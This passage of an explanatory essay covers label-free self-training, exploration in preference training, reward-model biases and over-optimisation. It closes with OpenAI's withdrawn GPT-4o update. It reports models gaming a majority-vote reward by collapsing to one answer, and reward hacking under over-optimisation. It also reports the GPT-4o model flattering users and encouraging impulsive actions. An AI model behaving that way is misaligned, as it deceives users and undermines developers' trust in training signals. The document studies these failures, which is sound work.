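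Wrong votes on different questions pushed the parameters in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out, while correct answers pushed them in a shared direction. In five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed the same way as the update from true answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, the update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions where the majority answer was wrong.

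The mistakes cancel out only if they are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues found that the update kept its direction when they reversed up to 30% of the true labels at random, but lost it when they reversed the same share by targeting the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers. These measurements describe single updates. Over a whole training run, the model that learned from true answers still finished ahead.

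Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation. Early in training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were right, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly earned no reward. However, a rule that never gave any reward would have been right about 87% of the time, since the model solved only about 13% of the problems at first.

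### Longer training runs

In longer runs, the gains often disappear. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 competition problems. The model's accuracy on other tests roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This earns the full reward because all the samples agree.

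He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same collection. At first it did as well as a model trained on true answers, but even with the most stable settings it collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps, and only a model specialised in mathematics made lasting gains. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly but then gave "0" as its final answer so that its samples would match.

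The number of training questions affects whether the model collapses. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 questions, but did with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with only a few questions, a model can settle on a separate answer to each. Once all its samples agree, every sample earns the same reward and training has no further effect. With a constant supply of new questions, giving the same answer to everything becomes an easy way to earn the reward. This affects all questions alike, so the resulting errors would not cancel out as unrelated errors do.

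He et al. also trained the model on 32 questions chosen because its majority answer was initially wrong. The majority answers stayed wrong for almost all of training, yet the model improved on other mathematics tests, so wrong votes alone don't cause a collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues found further evidence that the feedback causes the collapse. They collected votes from the original model once and used those labels throughout training. Accuracy reached about the same level as with constantly updated votes, and training remained stable. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, as did stopping early, which can be done with a small set of questions with known answers.

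### Rewarding rare answers

Developers can also add exploration to the reward itself. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B a bonus for rare answers. With eight samples per question, the bonus was

0.6 × log(8 / number of samples with that answer)

If seven samples agree and one differs, the majority answer scores 1 + 0.08 = 1.08, and the rare one scores 1.25. The rare answer therefore becomes more probable, and the model's answers don't become unanimous.

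The researchers used 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's majority answer was initially wrong on half of them. On some of these problems, the model's answers were not nearly unanimous before training. After 200 training steps without the bonus, the model gave a single answer at least 95% of the time on 66% to 79% of that group. With the bonus, it did so on less than 2%. But the model collapsed in all five runs when the researchers added the bonus after the algorithm had rescaled the rewards from the vote.

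| After training | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A single sample is correct | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 samples is correct | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A reward model picks a correct answer from 32 samples | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers available but made a typical answer worse. It helped mainly when something other than the vote chose among the samples, and even then the untrained model did better, at 60.3%.

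Hwang and Hwang proved that, when a model learns a single question, exploration that treats all answers alike can't change their order. On question B, it would keep the correct answer from disappearing, but the wrong one would still lead. Putting the correct answer ahead requires information about which answer is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets this information by checking the answers with external tools, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

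## Exploration in training on human preferences

Unlike a majority vote among a model's own answers, training on human preferences uses judgement from outside the model. But raters can judge only the responses they see, and those come from the model being trained.

### The training loop as a market

In each round, raters compare the policy's responses, developers update the reward model and then the policy, and the updated policy generates the next responses. Responses that raters prefer therefore become more likely to appear again, much as products that sell well become more visible in a market ranked by popularity.

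This is only an analogy, since raters don't see earlier votes. A reward model also scores responses by their features, so one comparison changes the scores of many similar responses, including some the policy has never written. But past approval still affects which responses raters see, so a mistaken score can keep a good response away from the people who could correct it.

How strongly approval affects exposure depends on a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model. The penalty is a weight λ multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The policy with the best balance of score and penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

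starting probability × exp(score / λ)

Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of response once in 10,000 times, and all its other responses have equal scores. The table shows how often the new policy would write the rare kind:

| Penalty weight λ | If its score is 1 point higher | If its score is 1 point lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027% | 1 in 27,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 1 in 1.5 million |
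| 0.1 | 69% | 1 in 220 million |

Raters prefer a response with a one-point advantage 73% of the time. At λ = 0.1, that advantage is enough to turn a very rare response into the usual one. A response mistakenly scored one point too low becomes so rare that raters will probably never see it again. A small λ therefore acts somewhat like a high rank exponent in the market models, because most of the exposure goes to the current leaders.

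Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that after a little unfavourable feedback, a policy may quickly stop producing a whole class of responses that includes some very good ones, and that this mistake may last for many rounds.

### What passive exploration costs

In passive exploration, raters compare whatever responses the policy produces. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) describes this as standard practice. If a kind of response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the policy has to write 10,000 responses on average before one appears, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of at least one. With two responses in each comparison, developers would pay for about 5,000 labels on average before a rater saw the first example.

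Active exploration can reduce the number of labels. If the policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, the rare kind of response appears for about one prompt in 625. A method that always chose it for comparison would need about 625 labels instead of 5,000. However, the policy would still have to write 10,000 responses, and reducing that number requires changing what the policy writes.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that passive exploration can be extremely slow when the penalty is weak. They studied online direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. In their example there are only two possible responses, and the starting model almost never writes the better one. With a probability that doesn't shrink as λ falls, the policy stays at least 1/8 of a point below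 the best achievable value for the first

½ × exp(1 / (8λ))

comparisons. This is about 260 comparisons at λ = 0.02, 134,000 at λ = 0.01 and 36 billion at λ = 0.005. When λ is small, the best policy may consist almost entirely of a response that the starting model hardly ever writes, and passive exploration has to wait for that response to turn up by chance. The result applies to an unfavourable starting model, so it doesn't mean that training is usually this slow.

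### When passive exploration is enough

In the earlier bandit examples, users who followed the greedy rule could abandon a good option forever. Preference training partly guards against this because the policy keeps choosing at random among many responses. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a method that uses its current estimates without an exploration bonus. They proved that its total loss grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

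Their proof relies on the penalty. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any set of scores changes a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(1/λ). At λ = 1, every response keeps at least 37% of its starting probability, so raters continue to see it. The method also draws one response in each pair from the starting model, which adds variety.

This is compatible with the result of Xie and colleagues, because the upper limit on the loss also contains the factor exp(1/λ), which is about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, found that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, and added exploration has the better one when the penalty is weak. These guarantees are upper limits on the loss, so the approach with the better guarantee may not work better in a particular case.

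A strong penalty also lowers the standard of success. Loss here measures how far a policy falls short of the one that scores best after the penalty is subtracted. In the table above, at λ = 1, that best policy writes the better response only 0.027% of the time, so an algorithm can learn it quickly and still almost never give users the better response.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) instead examines how quickly the reward model learns to identify the best response. If one response is always clearly better than the rest, the total expected loss from using the reward model's top choice stays below a fixed limit, however long training continues. The reward model can therefore identify the best response while the policy still writes others, so a developer could generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score. But the guarantee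 doesn't cover near-ties, and training with this penalty can only change the probabilities of responses the starting model can already write.

### Optimism bonuses

Active methods often add a bonus for uncertainty, like the optimistic users in the bandit models who gave options with few trials another chance. Zhang, Tang and colleagues use the language model's internal activity to describe how two responses differ, and give a larger bonus when raters have judged few pairs that differ in similar ways. In the simplest case, the bonus is proportional to 1 / √(1 + n), where n is the number of similar comparisons, so it falls to a tenth of its original size after 99 of them.

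Xie and colleagues use a simpler bonus that needs no separate measure of uncertainty. Their method, XPO, compares a response from the current policy with one from the starting model. An extra training term lowers the probability of the starting model's responses and so shifts probability towards less familiar ones. In a small experiment, XPO matched the performance of passive methods while using much less preference data.

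A bonus can still lead raters to the wrong comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows this for an earlier method called VPO. In its example, the best of three answers scores 1 and the other two score 0. VPO favours answers when their comparison with a fixed standard is uncertain, and here that standard consists mostly of the best answer.

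All three answers start out equally likely, so the first comparison leaves out the best one with probability (2/3)², or 4/9. VPO then has little information about how the two poor answers compare with the best, and its bonus makes both of them more likely. But VPO draws both responses in the next comparison from this new policy, so raters mostly compare the poor answers with each other. Those comparisons provide no information about the best answer, so the uncertainty that produced the bonus remains.

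The policy has at least a 16% chance of staying at least half a point below the best for up to ½ × exp(r/λ) rounds, where r is the highest score the algorithm allows. For a choice among three answers, that is about 11,000 rounds if r is ten times λ.

In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) found that one common formulation of the exploration bonus has no effect, since training with or without it leads to the same set of policies. With some other penalties for moving away from the starting model, the bonus favours responses that model already writes often. This happens because the bonus depends on how well a policy can score while staying close to the starting model, and the easiest way to increase it is to raise the scores of familiar responses. Their corrected bonus favours rare responses, and it generally did better than passive exploration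 in their tests.

### Why raters need strong alternatives to compare

Even when a good response reaches raters, the comparison may reveal little if the other response is poor. Suppose two responses have scores of 8 and 9, and developers want to learn which is better by comparing each with a third response. The table shows roughly how many comparisons they need for the expected difference in win rates to reach two standard errors:

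| Score of the third response | Win rate of the 8 | Win rate of the 9 | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 73% | 70 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1,500 |
| 0 | 99.97% | 99.99% | 80,000 |

Two good responses will both beat a very weak one nearly every time, so only their rare losses show which is better. The number of comparisons needed to tell them apart grows exponentially with the gap in scores between them and the weak response. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that all earlier guarantees for online preference training had this exponential dependence on the range of possible scores.

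The SE-POPO method replaces the comparison policy in stages. The first stage compares the policy in training with the starting model. Comparisons with a weak policy can't identify the best policy, but they can find one that is better than the weak policy by a fixed amount. That better policy becomes the comparison policy in the next stage. The number of stages grows in proportion to the range of scores, and the number of comparisons guaranteed to be enough grows with at most the seventh power of that range. Doubling the range can therefore multiply the number of comparisons by 128, but for large ranges this growth is far slower than exponential.

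Li and Yan solve the same problem by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the responses used for comparison improve as the policy does. They prove that the number of comparisons needed no longer grows exponentially, although their proof covers only a single prompt with a fixed list of answers.

The measured gains are much smaller than one might expect from the theory. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, using the same reward model to label pairs and judge the results. On new prompts, the final win rate was 72.4% with passive DPO, 73.0% with XPO and 73.3% with SE-POPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test that uses a different judge and corrects for length, the scores were 36.1, 38.2 and 40.1, respectively. SE-POPO's responses were about 4% longer than passive DPO's, which the researchers attribute to the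 bonus.

They also tested the choice of opponent separately, using DPO without a bonus. When both responses came from the current policy, the win rate against the original model rose from 87.0% after the second round to 91.2% after the third. When one response came from the original model, it rose only from 86.8% to 89.4%. This fits the theory, since the policy was already winning most of its comparisons with the original model and had little left to learn from more of them.

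### A large test at Google DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues tested exploration on a much larger scale. They started with a Gemma model of 9 billion parameters that had already learned from examples of good answers. For training they used 200,000 different prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, with one comparison per prompt. They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Training | Pair for the rater |
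|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after collecting all the labels | Random |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | From scratch each time, on all labels so far | Random |
| Online | Current policy | Small updates after every 64 labels | Random two of sixteen |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Small updates after every 64 labels | The most informative two of sixteen |

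Earlier online algorithms tended to improve for a while and then get much worse. In the usual update, a response's probability rises or falls in proportion to a signal, p − ½, where p is its predicted chance of beating the other response. To prevent the decline, the researchers added a small positive number to this signal. If p is 0.7 for one response, for example, the two responses have signals of +0.20 and −0.20. Adding 0.05 changes these to +0.25 and −0.15, so the update encourages the better response more than it discourages the worse one.

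Their penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions, not to the starting model as in the proof by Wu, Yang and colleagues. The policy can therefore move far from the starting model over many updates, and the proof's limit on how rare a response can become doesn't apply.

Information-directed exploration requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. To estimate it, the researchers added 100 small networks that share the main model's internal representation but start from different random values. Each network separately predicts which response the rater will choose. Together, they increased the number of parameters by less than 5%.

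For each prompt, the algorithm considers all 120 possible pairs of the sixteen responses and selects the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. Suppose four networks all give the first response in a pair a 50% chance of winning. Because their predictions agree, another label for that pair would provide little information. If their predictions for another pair are 10%, 90%, 20% and 80%, the average is also 50%, but at least two of the networks must be badly wrong, and a label would help to show which ones.

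In one example, the task was to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", which differ in meaning, so the rater's choice shows which judgement they prefer.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. It also needed fewer generated responses. Counting those used to update the policy, it needed about 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels, while offline training needed about 800,000 for 200,000 labels.

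Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method would need only a million labels to match offline training on a billion. They extrapolated this from curves fitted to the measured win rates. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the offline experiment used, so a small error in the shape of the offline curve could change the prediction considerably.

### Online updates and directed exploration

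The tenfold saving comes from both online updates and directed exploration. Comparing the online algorithm with the information-directed one mostly isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen, since both update their policies in the same way. Asghari and colleagues plot a separate win-rate curve for each algorithm and conclude that online learning and directed exploration each bring large gains, but they don't say how many labels each saves.

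The online method collects labels on newer responses than the offline method, but it also adds the positive number to the training signal and learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen responses, while the offline method updates its policy on random pairs. Some of the online method's gain over the offline method may therefore come from better use of the reward model rather than fresher labels.

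*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from choosing pairs actively instead of at random in online DPO. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several automatic judges, active selection did not consistently improve win rates, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

The clearest benefit of active selection was that it kept one small model, Gemma-2B, stable. With random selection, the model's average accuracy on general-knowledge and reasoning tests fell by 9.6 or 12.4 percentage points, depending on the judge, because some runs failed badly. With active selection, it changed by less than half a point.

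However, the active method in this study chose pairs very differently from DeepMind's algorithm, which picks pairs on which its networks disagree. The study's method first picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were most varied, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in score. With a three-point difference, the model already gives one response a 95% chance of winning, so the label will usually match the prediction. The negative result is therefore good evidence against this selection rule, but weak evidence against choosing pairs by uncertainty.

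The benefit may also depend on how many labels are available. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that selecting pairs adaptively clearly beats selecting them at random when human feedback is scarce, because random pairs are often redundant.

### Simulated raters and human raters

The DeepMind study used simulated raters. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored each response. The Bradley-Terry formula converted the two scores into probabilities, which were used to choose the preferred response at random. The researchers used a much larger model for the rater than for the policy so that its preferences would be complex, like people's.

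The same simulated rater also judged the final win rates, on 1,000 held-out prompts. If the rater wrongly favored confident answers, for example, a policy that learned to sound confident would win more often without giving better answers. The study therefore shows that exploration can speed up learning what a rater approves of, but not that it improves quality at the same rate.

One of the researchers' examples has a checkable answer. The problem is to find how far a person walked, given that they would have gone 20 km further at 14 km/h instead of 10 km/h. The policy trained with information-directed exploration correctly answered 50 km, while the policy trained offline answered 33.33 km. But one example chosen by the researchers isn't enough to tell how often approval and correctness went together.

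The simulation also made learning easier because the rater's choices exactly followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward model assumed. Human raters disagree with one another and get tired. They may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no single set of scores can represent.

Some evidence suggests that updating the policy between rounds of human feedback helps. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the teams behind Claude and Llama 2 found significant improvements from repeated rounds of preference training. This supports collecting labels on newer responses, but it doesn't show whether choosing the most informative pairs helps.

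*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used existing preference data sets to test a method for choosing informative pairs. Such a test is partial because an algorithm can choose only among pairs that already have labels. The test can't measure what happens when each choice changes the responses that the policy writes next.

A test with people would also need to measure their time. In another DeepMind example, the prompt asked for the main reason an article gave for a 1933 order on gold. The least informative pair of responses gave the same reason in slightly different words, while the most informative pair gave different explanations, both of which a rater would have to check against the article. If informative pairs took twice as long to judge, a tenfold reduction in labels would be only a fivefold reduction in raters' time.

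## What raters and reward models approve of

Exploration helps developers learn what raters prefer, but raters can be wrong. Random mistakes, such as those from a moment's inattention, average out over many votes. But a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for long answers, remains however many votes are collected.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but 60% of raters prefer the longer one. The table shows how often a majority vote would pick it:

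| Number of votes | Chance that the longer answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% |

With 10,000 votes, the longer answer's measured share would be 60%, give or take one percentage point. That looks like conclusive evidence that it is better, even though the two answers are equally good. The votes would look the same if the longer answer really were better and 40% of raters picked the other one by mistake.

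A reward model that learns from these votes gives the longer answer a bonus of log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41 points. Training then magnifies the bonus. If the policy starts out writing short and long answers equally often, it ends up writing long ones 60% of the time with a penalty weight λ of 1, 88% at λ = 0.2, and 98% at λ = 0.1. The bonus can also outweigh real differences in quality. A short answer has to be good enough for unbiased raters to prefer it 60% of the time to earn the same reward as a long one.

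Random error does less damage. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human raters. In one test they made its choices partly random, which changed about a third of its 300,000 labels. Smaller reward models trained on these labels still helped select better responses, and the benefit grew with the number of labels in much the same way.

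Real preference data contain both kinds of mistake. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to predict which of two responses people had preferred in a public data set from Anthropic. All ten scored below 0.74, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The researchers attribute this to subtle differences between the responses and inconsistent raters. But when they added four simple measurements, including the response's length, its toxicity and whether it was a refusal, the best score rose to 0.84. Some of what looked like noise was therefore probably a consistent pattern. Not every such pattern is a bias, since raters have good reason to dislike toxic responses.

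### Lists, long words and flattery

Testing whether a reward model responds to a superficial feature requires changing only that feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to contain more of it. They then had the model reverse the change in a second rewrite and compared the two rewrites, so both answers carried the same traces of rewriting. Four reward models scored each pair, three commercial language models judged it, and three people said which answer they preferred.

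The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. Across all five features, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

How often the reward models disagreed with people varied greatly between features. They disagreed in only 12.6% of the pairs for lists, which people mostly liked too, but in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The 40.6% disagreement for flattery is hard to interpret because people chose the flattering version only about half the time. If people were almost evenly split on each pair, the majority of three votes was close to a coin toss, and any reward model would have disagreed with it about half the time. The three commercial models chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, which is clearer evidence of a problem.

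All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its comparisons. When only one response contained a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose that one 54.4% of the time.

A reward model can turn such a mild tendency into a nearly constant preference, just as a majority vote does. A share of 54.4% corresponds to a bonus of only 0.18 points, but that bonus puts the answer with jargon ahead every time two answers are otherwise equal. The experiment recorded which version scored higher but not by how much, so some of these preferences may be weak. They also differed from people's preferences. On the rewritten pairs, more of a feature went with slightly less approval from people (average correlation −0.12) and more approval from the reward models (+0.36).

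The researchers then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, rewrote the losing response to add it, and trained the models further on the new pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Because the feature was always in the losing response in the new pairs, the reward models learned to score lists lower even where people found them helpful.

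### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have known about the preference for long answers for years, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a public ranking, on school mathematics problems, where long and short answers can be equally correct. The oldest model did no better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it readily picked correct answers that were more than twice as long as the wrong ones. Several of the newer models penalized wordiness so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

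All five reward models also penalized expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at scoring it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Between two wrong answers, they scored the confident one higher. Training a policy with such a reward model would reward it for sounding certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

To test for sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to questions that the reward model could already judge correctly. The table shows how often each one then favoured the user's answer:

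| Reward model | When the user was wrong | When the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63% | 60% |

The ideal values are 0% and 100%. The three Skywork reward models had the same training but started from different language models. Their agreement with wrong users ranged from 24% to 43%, so the preference data can't be the only source of the bias.

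Reward models also favour the writing styles of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, the researchers measured how much probability one language model assigned to the text compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in how the responses ranked. For some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation. Some of this preference may be justified, because text that resembles a strong model's writing may also be better. But if a developer pairs a policy with a reward model that favours its style, the policy could get high scores that have little to do with quality.

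Some of these biases were easy to reduce. The researchers found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separated long answers from short ones, or hesitant from confident ones, and subtracted it. In the oldest reward model, this reduced the correlation between length and reward on a separate test from 0.61 to 0.07. The same method failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also removed something useful, such as agreement with users who were right. Even successful corrections may have little effect on the final answers. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, removing the length bias raised their average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

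### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also favour text that reads the way they expect. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. It measured how typical each response was by the probability that a large base model gave its words. A response's odds of a higher helpfulness rating rose by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47 for each standard deviation by which it was more typical than the other. The pairs matched only on correctness, so part of the effect could be legitimate, since typical text may be clearer and therefore more helpful.

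Even a slight preference of this kind can reduce variety. Suppose raters' approval equals quality plus w times the logarithm of the response's starting probability. A reward model that predicts this approval perfectly will include the second term. The trained policy's probabilities are then proportional to

(starting probability)^(1 + w/λ) × exp(quality / λ)

When several responses are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. With four equally good jokes and λ = 0.1, the probabilities are:

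| | Before training, or w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke 1 | 40% | 53% | 79% |
| Joke 2 | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| Joke 3 | 20% | 13% | 2.5% |
| Joke 4 | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |

Raters can favor the first joke even if none of them thinks it is the funniest. A slight preference for the familiar breaks the tie, and training makes the model repeat that choice for every user. The values of w here are invented. The researchers' estimate of the real weight can't be used directly in the formula, because they based it on the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

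*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that the bias towards typical text persists as preference data grow. It also reports that supervised fine-tuning on example answers can leave a model with too little or too much variety, depending on the model and the data, so not every stage of training necessarily reduces variety.

The model can still produce much of the variety, and users can recover some of it by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses with a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. Most of the gain may come from asking for several responses. On a four-point scale, people rated the diversity of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities, although the probabilities made more difference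 for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for responses with probabilities did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse.

### Pushing too hard on an imperfect reward

A reward model can be accurate enough to improve a policy at first and still make it worse in the end, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by treating one large reward model as the truth and training smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses. They then selected responses, or trained a policy, to score well on a small reward model and checked the results against the large one.

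In the simplest method, the policy writes n responses to each prompt and the small reward model picks its favourite. The average true score closely followed

true score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, which here equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, for example, the scores would be:

| Responses to choose from | True score |
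|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 0.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but its formula has b × log d in place of b × d.

Random error alone would not normally cause the fall. Suppose a response's measured score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A response that scores two points above average then has an expected true quality one point above average, and one that scores four points above has an expected true quality two points above. Half the measured gain is error, but choosing higher scores still improves true quality on average.

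Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from responses unlike those in the training data. For instance, if the longer answer was always better in the comparisons raters saw, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers far longer than any the raters saw, and the extra length no longer improves them.

Fresh labels can correct that kind of mistake because raters see the overlong answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final true score by b × d × log k, assuming a and b stay the same from round to round. But fresh labels help only if raters judge the new answers correctly. The experiment treated the large reward model as correct by definition, so the curve doesn't account for any difference between what raters choose and what is good, as the researchers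 acknowledge.

Later work found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. One reason could be that length is only one of many features a policy can exploit.

In Aouad and colleagues' theory of how much extra labels help, the best achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by about 41%, and another 41% would take a trillion. Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit this pattern well, although a plain logarithm fit about equally well for the smallest reward model. The theory covers comparisons that developers choose in advance, so it doesn't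 rule out the larger savings that DeepMind's researchers reported for choosing pairs during training. It also suggests that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of this problem in a widely used product. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data.

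In OpenAI's usual checks before release, automated tests generally looked good. In A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to release the model because it gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions.

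OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were not an independent check on the new reward signal, because they measured much the same thing. They tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in these tests, and a larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the result without correcting for this. The testers' unease was weaker evidence statistically, but it didn't depend on users' clicks.

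OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the thumbs-up signal, may have combined to cause the sycophancy, though each had looked beneficial on its own. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made the effects worse in some cases. OpenAI didn't publish a test with each change removed in turn, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

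OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

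In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose flattering answers only about half the time, but they were judging replies to somebody else's question. ChatGPT's users were rating praise of themselves. This difference may explain why paid raters can miss a bias that appears in feedback from users.

### When approval is the right measure

Approval can still be useful. OpenAI describes the thumbs signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Gao and colleagues also found that a moderate amount of training on an imperfect reward improved the responses before further training made them worse.

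For some qualities, there may be no better standard than what people like. If readers find a list easier to follow than a paragraph, the list is better for them, and a developer who corrects for this preference makes the answers worse. The same is true of warmth, humour and the amount of detail. Arena's style correction is useful for comparing the substance of models' answers, but someone choosing a chatbot for everyday conversation may reasonably care about style too.

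Tastes differ, however, and a reward model that gives each response a single score can only reflect a compromise between them. OpenAI said that no single default could suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week, and that it was working on letting users choose among several personalities. That choice makes sense for tone but not for facts, because a wrong answer is no better when the user likes it.

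Long-term satisfaction should catch some errors that a quick click misses, such as advice that sounds good and then fails. But it is still a form of approval, and someone who follows bad medical or financial advice may never connect the result with the chatbot and may keep rating it highly.
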